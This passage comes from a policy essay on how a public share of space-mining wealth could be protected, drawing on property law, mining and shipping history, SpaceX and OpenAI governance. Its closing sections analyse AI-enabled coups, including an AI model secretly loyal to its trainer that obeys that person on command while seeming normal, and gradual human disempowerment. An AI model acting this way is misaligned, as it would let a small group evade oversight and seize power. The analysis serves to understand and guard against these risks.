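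John Peck sold 15,000 of these acres to Robert Fletcher, who then sued Peck because the repeal seemed to make the title worthless. (The two were probably cooperating to get a ruling.) In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Peck. Marshall agreed that a legislature may repeal an earlier one's general laws, but held that it could not undo a completed sale, because "the past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power." He treated the sale as a contract, and the US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts. That general rule was enough to protect honest buyers, even though the Constitution didn't mention Georgia's land.

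Marshall suggested that Georgia could have cancelled the titles of the guilty companies, so the resale made the corrupt sale permanent. A space company that obtained its mining rights by bribery would have good reason to sell them quickly to pension funds that knew nothing about the bribery.

In Fletcher v. Peck, the law protected only the claims that judges recognised as property. Congress paid $5 million in 1814 to acquire the disputed territory and settle the investors' claims. The Native American peoples who lived there had no part in the case, and Peck's lawyers dismissed their title as mere occupancy for hunting.

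### Buying back an earlier government's decision

A government that cannot cancel a title can still buy it. Eminent domain is the power to take property for public use, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for what it takes. Serkin, in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, sees eminent domain as the main way for governments to escape their predecessors' commitments. In 1795, for example, Vermont gave a company the right to run a toll bridge. More than 40 years later, the town of Brattleboro wanted a free road across the river, so it took the company's right and paid for it.

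A later government needs extra votes to undo a constitutional clause and money to undo a property right. Serkin studies American local governments, which cannot pass unrepealable laws but regularly bind their successors by signing contracts, granting property, borrowing or building. A developer who has begun spending money because of a permit often gains a vested right to finish, even if the next council opposes the project. A space company with a licence and a half-built refinery might claim the same right.

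Courts do not always enforce such commitments. Massachusetts chartered a toll bridge over the Charles River in 1785 and later chartered a competitor, which immediately cut the first company's revenue. The Supreme Court rejected the owners' claim in 1837 because their charter did not expressly promise a monopoly, although Serkin has little doubt that both sides had understood it to grant one.

In 1869 Illinois gave a railway more than 1,000 acres under Lake Michigan along the Chicago waterfront, and four years later it repealed the grant. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld the repeal, reasoning that a state holds such waters in trust for the public. Judges could in principle treat space resources the same way, but this seems unlikely in the United States, whose government denies that space is a global commons.

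Compensation also depends on a constitution that guarantees it. In 1964 Britain's highest court ruled that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed during the Second World War. The next year Parliament cancelled that right retroactively.

If lawmakers write the example clause as a levy, the public has no comparable protection, even in a country with a strong compensation rule. Residents own the $100 they received last year, but next year's payment depends on a general law, the kind that Marshall said any legislature may repeal.

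### Free minerals since 1872

The US General Mining Law of 1872 lets people stake claims on much federal land and keep the gold, copper or lithium they find. They can hold these claims indefinitely and pay the federal government no royalty on what they extract, according to GAO's *Federal Land Management* (2021). Mondaq's *Mining Law 2026* describes the 1872 law as still the principal law for such "hardrock" minerals on federal land. Claimholders pay a yearly fee of $200 per claim.

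Congress moved oil, gas and coal to a leasing system with royalties in 1920. Companies paid $96 billion in royalties on federal oil and gas between 2014 and 2024, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2025). GAO reported in 2020 that federal agencies generally do not record how much companies extract in hardrock minerals, because they have no royalty to calculate. Voters therefore cannot find out exactly how much royalty revenue the public forgoes on these minerals.

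The 1920 law preserved valid existing claims, including claims to oil shale. In 1986 the government sold 82,000 acres of oil-shale land in Colorado to claim holders for $2.50 an acre, 66 years after Congress stopped allowing new oil-shale claims.

Claim holders and mining states have also resisted a hardrock royalty. In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set a royalty of 8% for new mines and 4% for existing ones. It died in the Senate, whose majority leader, Harry Reid, represented Nevada, the largest gold-producing state. The Wilderness Society, a conservation group that criticises the law, counts more than 510,000 claims on over 10 million acres.

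Reformers now make allowances for existing claim holders. The U.S. Congress' *Mining Waste, Fraud, and Abuse Prevention Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill, would close federal land to new claims, but many existing holders could keep theirs for up to ten years and convert them into leases without competitive bidding if they had found a valuable deposit. A Senate bill would charge a royalty of 5% to 8% of gross income, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to modify the requirements applicable to locatable minerals*. PolicyRisk's *Federal Mining Law & Mineral Resources* (2026) reports that there was still no federal royalty in May 2026.

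Mining companies reply that deposits are rare and expensive to find, so few people would look for them without secure rights. This is a good argument for secure title but a weaker one for charging no royalty. The obstacle to a royalty is mostly political, since Congress could charge one on new claims without compensating anyone. The US space law of 2015 also gives companies ownership without charge, but so far, far fewer people have a stake in defending it.

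### A title does not exempt its owner from tax

Owning minerals usually doesn't protect a company from a later tax on them. In a separate opinion in Fletcher v. Peck, Justice William Johnson distinguished "the right of jurisdiction and the right of soil". A legislature that sells land gives up its ownership but can still govern the new owner. All the western states that GAO examined collect royalties or similar taxes on mining, even though the federal government charges no hardrock royalty.

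The Jicarilla Apache Tribe in New Mexico leased land to oil companies from 1953 in return for a royalty. In 1976 it added a tax on the oil and gas they extracted. The companies argued that their leases settled what they owed, but in 1982 the Supreme Court upheld the tax because the tribe had never clearly given up its power to tax. By the same reasoning, a parliament could introduce a 10% levy on asteroid mines it had already licensed.

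A government could lose the option to impose later levies by promising not to use it. New Jersey exempted some land from tax in 1758, and in 1812 the Supreme Court held that the exemption still protected people who had since bought the land. A space licence that promised "no further charges" could have the same effect. Lawmakers should therefore avoid such promises and include in every licence the warning about later levies suggested in the section on mining laws.

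The power to tax considerably reduces the legal advantage companies gain from an early grant, but it gives the public no lasting right to the money.

### Giving the public a title of its own

A landowner who lets a company mine often keeps a royalty interest, which is a share of the output or of its value. A legislature could similarly let companies acquire only nine tenths of what they extract in space. The Outer Space Treaty bars the state from owning an asteroid, so the state has no land from which to reserve a share. But national law gives the company its title to the extracted metal, and that law could assign a tenth of the metal to a fund at the moment of extraction. In the earlier example, the fund would own $10 billion of the $100 billion in metals and pay $6 billion of the $60 billion cost, leaving it with $4 billion, the same amount as the levy.

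If the state holds this interest, a later government can give it away. Serkin notes that a government that sells land but keeps a conditional right to it can always release that right. Texas gave up its mineral rights on a large scale. Under rules inherited from Spain and Mexico, it had kept the minerals when it granted land, but its 1866 constitution gave them to the landowners, 35 years before drillers struck the state's first great oilfield.

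An independent owner would make the interest harder to give away. Serkin's *Entrenching Environmentalism* describes a town that gave a conservation group the development rights over land the town owned. A later council that wants to build there has to get those rights back, probably by buying them. Serkin considers this nearly the same as a ban on development that can't be repealed. For a space fund, the owner could be a foundation whose trustees the residents elect.

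The foundation should collect from companies directly, because the treasury's promise to pay is worth less. After the Civil War, Louisiana and North Carolina amended their constitutions to prohibit full repayment of certain bonds. According to David Law, the Supreme Court repeatedly turned bondholders away because states are immune from many lawsuits.

In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised bondholders of their Port Authority to limit how much of its reserves it could spend on commuter trains without the bondholders' consent. The states repealed the promise in the 1970s, but the Supreme Court struck down the repeal. Lawmakers could use this precedent by selling bonds to be repaid from the space levy. The buyers could then sue if a government abolished the levy, though they would stop caring about the levy once they were repaid.

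### What states did with their school lands

Starting in 1785, Congress reserved one of the 36 square-mile lots in each new western township to support schools. Later states received more, and New Mexico and Arizona, which joined the Union in 1912, got four lots in each township. That is one ninth of the land, close to the tenth in the example clause.

Early terms were loose, and many states sold most of their lots. Nevada received more than two million acres of school land and has about 3,000 left. Mississippi sold some of its land in the 1850s and lent the proceeds to railways that were then destroyed in the Civil War. When school officials sued more than a century later, the Supreme Court held that the state's immunity barred their claim to the lost money.

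Congress set stricter terms for New Mexico and Arizona. It named the beneficiaries, required the states to auction land for at least its appraised value, and told the US Attorney General to sue over any breach. When New Mexico tried to spend 3% of its income from this land on advertising the state to settlers and investors, the federal government sued and won in 1919. New Mexico still owns about nine million acres, and oil companies pay large royalties on some of them. The royalties go into a fund, and in 2022 the state needed approval from both its voters and Congress to withdraw more from it each year.

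New Mexico's oil gave it an unusually good reason to keep its land, so the strict terms don't fully explain why it did. Mississippi's schools were also the intended beneficiaries of a trust but still lost their money. The outside enforcer probably mattered more than the trust itself. A national space fund has no higher government to protect it, so the law would have to let ordinary recipients sue the trustees.

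### Shares that nobody can sell

Each resident could instead own a share in the fund directly. *AI 2040*'s plan would let people sell their claims to cosmic resources, and critics of that idea cite Russia. From 1992 Russia gave its citizens nearly 150 million vouchers, which they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash. A voucher sold for about $10 or less for much of the programme, and many people sold theirs because they needed money right away.

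The vouchers explain only part of how a few people came to control so much of Russian industry. In most privatised companies, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on favourable terms. In 1995 the government also handed banks large stakes in oil and metal companies as security for loans it never repaid. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped those deals, because the state was giving away shares it still owned.

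For more than 50 years, Alaska Natives have held shares they cannot sell. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving 44 million acres and almost $1 billion to corporations they owned, and it banned them from selling their shares for 20 years. In 1987, before the ban ran out, Congress extended it for each corporation until that corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The 1971 law also makes the regional corporations share 70% of their income from minerals and timber with one another. The corporations spent years in court over what counted as income before they settled in 1982.

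People born after 1971 received no shares at first, and only some corporations have voted to issue new ones. A space fund could avoid this exclusion by cancelling each share when its owner dies and creating one at each birth. The law would have to state from the start that everyone's payment will shrink as the population grows. Otherwise, existing owners might demand compensation, as Serkin thinks New York's taxi-licence owners might if the city doubled the number of licences.

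The main objection to unsellable shares is that they prevent useful trades. If a share pays $100 a year and investors expect a 5% return, it is worth about $2,000. Someone who needs $2,000 for a training course could gain far more from that money now than from $100 a year. The law could reduce this problem by letting people borrow against the next few payments but not the share itself. A complete ban makes the most sense if the payments become people's main income, because anyone who sold a share would then have little else to live on.

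A ban on sales also does not make a payment property. Americans cannot sell their Social Security pensions, and in 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that they had no accrued property right to them. The case concerned Ephram Nestor, whose pension the government stopped after deporting him for past membership in the Communist Party. State and local employees often have stronger rights because, as Serkin explains, courts came to treat their pensions as contracts. A space law should therefore expressly declare that each resident owns a share and is entitled to compensation if the state takes it.

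### Removing the 10% as a tax and as property

Suppose a later government has a simple majority in a country that guarantees compensation. The mine pays the public $4 billion a year, and investors expect a 10% return, so a permanent right to this income is worth $4 billion ÷ 0.10 = $40 billion.

| Form of the 10% | What the government must do to end it at existing mines | What it owes the public |
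|---|---|---:|
| Tax | Repeal the law | Nothing |
| Interest that the state reserved for itself | Release it to the company | Nothing |
| Interest that an independent foundation owns | Take it by eminent domain | $40 billion |
| Unsellable shares that 40 million residents own | Take them by eminent domain | $1,000 each |

The $40 billion assumes that income stays constant. If income doubled in each of the next three years and then levelled off at $32 billion, the right would be worth about $263 billion today. A government that expected this growth could take the interest just before it began and pay far too little if the court looked only at current income. The problem is worse when shares can't be sold, because the court has no market price to guide it. The law could set a compensation formula based on expected future income, as Chile's does for mining concessions, or let investors trade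 a small part of the foundation's interest to establish a price.

The government also has cheaper options than buying the public out. It could leave the public's 10% interest in existing mines alone and issue new licences without one, much as Massachusetts chartered a second bridge. In a space economy that doubled every year, the old mines would soon produce only a small fraction of the total. The government could also tax the payments, since the public's property is no more exempt from later taxes than a company's. A 75% tax would cut each resident's payment to $25, even though the foundation would still own its full 10% interest.

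A constitutional clause could close both gaps by voiding any licence that lacks the reserved interest and banning special taxes on the payments. It could be much shorter than a clause protecting the whole scheme, because it would not need to specify how the fund operates.

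## Can companies move beyond the reach of the rule?

A licence condition or a reserved interest binds only a company that needs the state's licence. The example clause covers everyone under the state's jurisdiction, so a company might escape it by moving to another country or reporting its profits there. At present a space company would struggle to move its launch sites, factories and customers, but it could move its profits much more easily. A powerful company may instead get the levy repealed.

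### What ties a space company to a state

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* reproduces, makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Private activity there requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "appropriate". If a company had its head office in Luxembourg, American owners and a launch site in New Zealand, three governments could claim the role. Article VI also contains no rules about money, so a government can supervise a mine properly without taxing it.

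Article VIII gives the state that registers a spacecraft "jurisdiction and control" over it and its crew. Under a 1975 convention, only a launching state can register a spacecraft. A launching state is one that launches the spacecraft, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Launching states are liable for the damage a spacecraft causes. A country that wanted to sell registrations to foreign companies would therefore have to take some part in their launches and accept liability for any damage.

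Registration covers machines that somebody launched. The ore was never launched, and neither was a factory that robots build on an asteroid from its iron, although the article's sentence on ownership does mention objects "constructed on a celestial body". If machines in space eventually build most new machines there, lawyers could dispute which state's registration covers the new ones. The company's home state would still have authority over the company itself.

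Launch licences give a government more immediate leverage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches from American soil and launches by American companies abroad. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches from New Zealand, therefore deals with both governments. In July 2024 the FAA grounded SpaceX's Falcon 9, the world's busiest rocket, for about two weeks after an upper stage failed. That September it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for earlier licence violations. A grounding would matter far more than a fine of that size to a company that owed a $4 billion levy. The FAA licenses launches mainly for safety and national security, so lawmakers would have to make payment of the levy a condition of the licence.

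Governments can also reach a space company through its money and customers on the ground, even when they cannot reach its satellites. In 2024 a Brazilian judge froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to collect fines from X, the social network Musk also owns. Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers but gave way within days. The state took $3.3 million from the two companies, according to the market-analysis site AllMind AI, which summarises SpaceX's own account.

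The United States has a much stronger hold on SpaceX. The company is a Texas corporation with its main offices at Starbase, Texas, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that the filing also gave outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances. A company that wants public investors has to publish audited accounts, which helps tax offices.

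### Moving the head office

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge voided Musk's pay package at Tesla. Moving abroad would be harder because American export controls require a company to get the government's permission before transferring rocket technology to a foreign firm. The US space-resource law also counts a foreign company as American if Americans hold the controlling interest. Congress used that definition to grant mining rights and could use it again to impose a levy.

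New companies can choose a country before they have any operations to relocate. Luxembourg requires a licensed mining company to have its head office there, but the owners can be foreign, so a foreign company needs only a Luxembourg subsidiary to hold the licence and own the metal. Planetary Resources, an American company that hoped to mine asteroids, set up a subsidiary there in 2016, and the government bought shares in the parent. The parent ran short of money, and an American software firm bought it in 2018. The Japanese lunar company ispace also has a Luxembourg subsidiary. Both companies kept their main base at home, so Luxembourg did not attract a whole industry.

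### What happened at sea

Shipping is the best-known case of companies choosing their regulator. A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and countries with open registers let foreign owners fly their flag for a fee. Critics call these flags of convenience. On 1 January 2026, the registers of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands held 447, 350 and 318 million deadweight tons of cargo capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Together they held about 45% of the world fleet's 2.5 billion tons. Greek companies own 397 million tons, more than those of any other country, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

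These registers no longer deserve their reputation for unsafe ships. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports on 19 criteria that the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, uses to rate flag states. The five largest open registers each had at most one potential weakness. One likely reason is that ports inspect foreign ships and can detain dangerous ones, so an owner gains little from a flag that tolerates them. (Smaller and fraudulent registers remain a problem. The UN's shipping agency is working on guidelines, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes them as non-mandatory.)

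Port inspections have not curbed tax competition in the same way. Open registers still compete by charging foreign owners little more than fees based on a ship's size. When more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals in 2021, they exempted most income from international shipping.

Shipping is a discouraging precedent because a sharing rule resembles a tax more than a safety standard. The rule on launching states makes it harder for countries to sell spacecraft registration, but a small country could meet the rule by procuring launches on a company's behalf. For a space company, the equivalent of a port is the launch site or the market where it sells its metal. But a cargo ship has to enter a port to earn money, while a machine that mines an asteroid to build more machines may never return to Earth.

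### Moving the profit

The company may not have to move any hardware to avoid much of the levy. In the earlier example, a company brings in metals worth $100 billion at a cost of $60 billion and owes $4 billion. Suppose it sells the metals in orbit to its own subsidiary in a country without a levy, and charges $70 billion. The parent reports a net value of $10 billion and owes $1 billion. The subsidiary resells the metals for $100 billion and owes no levy on the $30 billion difference.

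Tax authorities normally require related companies to charge each other the price that unrelated companies would pay. This works for copper, which unrelated companies trade every day. But if one company mines nearly all the metal in orbit and sells it mainly to its own subsidiaries, no such price exists.

A legislature could instead tax companies according to where their customers are. If residents of the country buy a quarter of the company's output, the country could claim its 10% on a quarter of the company's $40 billion worldwide net value, or $1 billion. The company would owe this wherever it had its head office, and could avoid it only by giving up those customers. If every country did the same, the total would again be $4 billion. This tax would still not cover sunlight or anything else that the company uses itself.

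### Staying at home and lobbying

The company would save more if the rule were repealed than it would through any of these exits, and it could keep its launch sites. Companies have influenced space law before. American firms lobbied for the 2015 law that let them own what they mine, according to Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections. A company that owed a levy of $4 billion a year could match that with about three weeks' worth of payments.

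Repeal would cost each of the country's 40 million residents $100 a year, too little for most people to hire a lobbyist. A party that gets $250 million from the company also has a reason to describe repeal as help for a national industry facing foreign competition. Flags of convenience would then help the company even if it never intended to leave, because it could threaten to.

### Mars as a "free planet"

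SpaceX has already written a form of exit from national law into its customer contracts. The 2025 version of Starlink's terms for American customers places services on or around the Earth and the Moon under Texas law. For services on Mars or on the way there, the customer agrees that Mars is "a free planet" where governments on Earth have no power. Disputes would be resolved under "self-governing principles" that settlers adopt later. The clause dates from 2020, when it named California instead of Texas (Coverage Critic, *Starlink's Terms Of Service & Mars*, 2020).

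The clause has almost no legal force against a state. It is part of a contract between SpaceX and people who want internet access, and private parties cannot remove a government's powers by contract. The space lawyer Salmeri (2020) argues in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says* that courts should treat the clause as void because the treaty's duties take precedence. Ground Based Space Matters' *Is Mars a “Free Planet,” and May No Country Authorize Martian Activities?* argues that Mars probably is free in one sense, since Article II forbids any country to claim it. But a country can have authority over its own companies on land it does not own, as it does over its ships at sea, and Article VI requires it to use that authority.

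Starlink loses nothing by keeping the clause, because another provision would keep the rest of the contract in force if a court struck the clause out. The clause mainly shows what the company would like to be true. SpaceX's decision to leave the Moon under Texas law is also revealing, because mining is likely to start there much sooner than on Mars.

### When one company supplies both rockets and AI

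On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok AI models, which had already taken over X. One company now owns the busiest rockets, the largest satellite network, a social network, and the data centres that train a leading family of AI models. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended filing for its share sale, describes plans for satellites that run AI in orbit and a "lunar mass driver", an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon. Wang (2026) reports that SpaceX also warned investors that orbital data centres and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be profitable. SpaceX expected to raise $75 billion from the share sale, which Law360's *SpaceX Launches Plans For Massive $75B IPO* called the largest in history.

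The US government and SpaceX depend on each other. AllMind AI estimates that the government provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. Officials who reviewed the contracts afterwards reportedly concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

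A government in this position might still write a levy but would hesitate to collect it. Under the example clause, the money goes to residents, while the company could retaliate by delaying the defence ministry's satellites. Officials might quietly accept inflated costs rather than risk that delay. The independent foundation suggested in the previous section would be a better collector because it doesn't buy launches.

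The balance of dependence also shifts as the company grows. Suppose it earns $20 billion a year, $4 billion of it from the government. If its other income rises tenfold, from $16 billion to $160 billion, the government's share falls from 20% to about 2.4%. By then the government may rely on the company for AI as well as launches. According to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*, the filing already allows for the possibility that SpaceX will put its own orbital computing ahead of additional government contracts.

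AI is currently easier to replace than launch, since several other American companies sell models that are as good or better. Launch has fewer suppliers, so a government that wants to be able to enforce a levy should pay to keep a second launch supplier in business. If that costs $1 billion a year and makes it possible to collect a $4 billion levy, the public gains much more than it spends.

### The Windfall Clause

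States may be unwilling to collect, but companies could bind themselves while they are still small. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers sign a contract to donate part of any extremely large future profits for the benefit of humanity. In a talk of the same name, O’Keefe defines a windfall as profits above about 1% of the world's economic output, or trillions of dollars a year. A company might sign because the promise earns goodwill now and costs nothing unless the company becomes richer than any in history.

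The proposal includes an example schedule that works like income tax bands. A company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. The schedule assumes world output of $100 trillion, slightly less than today's.

| Yearly profit | Windfall Clause | Example clause (10%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
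| $40 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | $50 billion |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | $200 billion |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $2 trillion |

The bands handle the extreme case better than a flat 10% does, because the company keeps a smaller share as it pulls ahead. But the promise would have no recipients to defend it for years, like a space fund before the first mine opens. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. By then the company might be able to ignore anyone entitled to sue. A company that reinvested everything in space and used the solar power it collected might also report little profit.

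### How OpenAI removed its cap

OpenAI made a stronger promise than the Windfall Clause, but withdrew it before it cost investors anything. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. All profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, according to a comparison of the old and new structures by the campaign Not For Private Gain.

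In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the cap and turn this company into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Chief executive Sam Altman told reporters that demand for AI was much higher than expected and that the new structure would make it easier to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). The investor SoftBank had promised up to $40 billion, but half depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap.

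Two state attorneys general could have stopped the plan. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". OpenAI had originally wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and the two officials made it give up that idea. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings announced that she would not object to the revised plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what she obtained:

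- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The list does not mention the profit cap. California's attorney general obtained a commitment that OpenAI would remain in California. A state should want this kind of promise from a space company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business.

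The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the cap in exchange for about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if their price rises steeply. Suppose the old caps had totaled $500 billion across all investors. Ignoring the extra shares, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| Total paid out over the company's life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
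|---:|---:|---:|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gains if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but it loses most if AI makes its owners richer than anyone has ever been, which is the case the cap was written for.

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reports.

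The cap lasted six years. Everyone who could have insisted on it wanted something else more. The investors wanted higher returns, the board wanted the investors' money, and the attorneys general gave priority to safety and control. The public was the beneficiary but took no part in the negotiations. A space company's voluntary promise would be even easier to withdraw if one person controlled the company. At SpaceX, Musk's special shares let him elect a majority of the board.

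### Which ties would last

While a company depends on Earth, a government is most likely to make it pay through its customers, bank accounts and launch sites. This works even if the company has moved its head office, as Starlink found in Brazil. If a levy applied to every company selling in the country and was a condition of every launch, a company would find it hard to avoid without the government's help.

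| Tie to Earth | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Launch sites and licences | Launchers on the Moon, and machines built in space |
| Customers and bank accounts | Using the metal and energy to expand instead of selling them |
| Imported parts, especially advanced chips | Chip factories in space |
| Owners and managers who live here | Protection by another state, or leaving Earth |

Companies could stop depending on customers quite early. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, the fastest-growing companies put their output back into growth, so they would have little to sell and few profits to pay out. Companies would probably depend on Earth for chips for longer, because only a few factories there can make advanced processors, and robots could make beams and solar panels from asteroid metal long before they could make those. Owners may be the last tie to Earth, because a government can still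 arrest a billionaire at home, even one who owns a mine in the asteroid belt, if it is willing to.

A state could use the early years to demand a security deposit from the company. Suppose the levy is $4 billion a year and the state makes the company deposit three years' worth, or $12 billion, with the public's foundation. After five doublings, the levy would be $128 billion a year, and the deposit would cover about five weeks of it. The state could require the company to top up the deposit before each shipment of chips, which would work for as long as the company needed the chips.

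## Does AI remove the people on whom enforcement depends?

At the end of 2026, people still do most of the jobs a government would need done to empty a space fund, and they could refuse. If AI takes over those jobs, the threat of refusal will weaken, and it could disappear long before AI replaces the last human official. A company also depends on accountants and engineers who might report that it is hiding what it mined. The effect of replacing any of these people depends on whose orders the AI obeys and whether it would carry out an illegal one.

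### The ten-group game with AI

In the earlier game, the government would lose 200 if all ten groups refused, or 20 per group, so it did not seize a fund worth 100. Suppose AI now does the work of six groups and obeys every order. Only four groups can still refuse, so the government would lose at most 4 × 20 = 80 by seizing the fund, less than the 100 it would gain.

The government would probably lose nothing. Each group refuses only if it expects at least five refusals, and four groups cannot produce five, so none will refuse unless some do so on principle.

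The first few replacements do not change the outcome. With six human groups left, a joint refusal still costs 120. With five, it costs exactly 100, and only if all five refuse. A country could therefore automate four groups, see no harm to the fund, and wrongly conclude that automating two more would be safe.

Now suppose all ten human groups are back, but the fund has grown until seizing it is worth 1,000. If everyone refuses, the government loses 200 and is still 800 better off.

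| Groups that can refuse | Gain from seizure | Cost if they all refuse | Gain minus cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| 6 | 100 | 120 | −20 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | +800 |

These separate ways for a sharing rule to fail need different remedies. Keeping people in every payment office does not protect a fund worth 1,000. Paying out all the money each year makes the fund less tempting, although a government that seized it would still get the income of later years. Even a small fund is unsafe if nobody can refuse to help seize it.

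The last row assumes that the government loses the same amount from each refusal, however rich the country becomes. If the people who refused also ran the mines, the government would lose more from their refusal as the mines grew. At 200 per group, it would lose 2,000 from ten refusals, enough to protect even the larger fund. But when robots run the mines, output can grow without increasing the loss from anyone's refusal, so AI could cause both failures at once.

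### Coups that need fewer accomplices

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how a small group could seize power without needing people who might refuse. MacAskill's summary for Forethought lists three dangers.

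One is AI that is loyal to a leader instead of an institution. A president could openly require the army's AI systems to obey the president personally, so that no general or court could countermand an order. This corresponds to openly removing groups from the ten-group game.

An AI model could also be secretly loyal to someone who helped train it, obeying that person on command and behaving normally the rest of the time. Several ministries could then adopt the model without knowing about this loyalty. This would be especially bad for coordination, because people who counted on others to refuse would discover too late that the plotters already controlled part of the government.

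Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyber-warfare or designing weapons. Officials could still refuse to help, but the group could find and punish them more easily or work around them.

Emptying a space fund would be much easier than staging a coup. A finance minister who controlled the AI that runs the payment system could redirect the money without the army's help. Precautions against coups would also help prevent this. MacAskill suggests strict limits on access, even for a company's senior executives, and oversight by more than one branch of government.

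### Losing bargaining power slowly

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even dictators need people to staff their security forces. As AI takes over this work, elections may continue while citizens lose the influence they had because the state needed them.

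This could happen through taxes. Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from people's wages and spending and $20 billion from companies. A protest that cut people's payments by a quarter would cost it 20% of its revenue. If automated companies grew until they paid $900 billion a year, the same protest would cost it about 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil income. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its elite and its army, and has less need to listen to everyone else.

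Police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse orders and come from the population it wants to control. AI could replace many of them and detect unrest before it spreads. If AI wrote and interpreted much of the law, the legal system could become harder for people to understand. Politicians might then ask an AI what "net value" means and accept an answer that few of them could check.

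Governments have reasons to let AI replace human officials and soldiers. An automated administration would be cheaper and faster, and a state that insisted on keeping people in these roles could fall behind its rivals. Obedient machines would also appeal to leaders who dislike being challenged.

The example clause would give people money without making the government depend on them. If wages fell and the payment became most people's main income, they would depend more on the government. A government that could delay individual payments could do so to punish critics. The requirement of equal payments helps, because singling people out would be an obvious breach.

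The slow version may not happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while six of the ten groups were still human, the fund in the game would remain safe. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since most of them do not work or serve in the army, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. But their votes matter because other people count them and act on the result, and AI could replace those people too. Norway also gives reason for doubt, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

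MacAskill is more pessimistic and thinks even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour. No country has reached that point, so the nearest evidence comes from oil states, though they still need human police.

### What governments and companies have automated so far

Plans to replace officials with AI are easier to find than offices that have done so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports of two such plans from early 2025. A US official watching DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, described its end goal as "replacing the human workforce with machines". A month later, Britain's prime minister was preparing to announce that AI should take over some of civil servants' work.

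The US federal civilian workforce shrank by more than 200,000 in 2025. Most of those who left resigned or retired, and the government hired few replacements, so the drop is a poor measure of how much work AI took over. The federal tax agency lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May, and the Treasury secretary told Congress that AI would help keep up collections. The tax agency is the most relevant case for a sharing rule, because a levy on net value depends on auditors who can challenge a company's costs.

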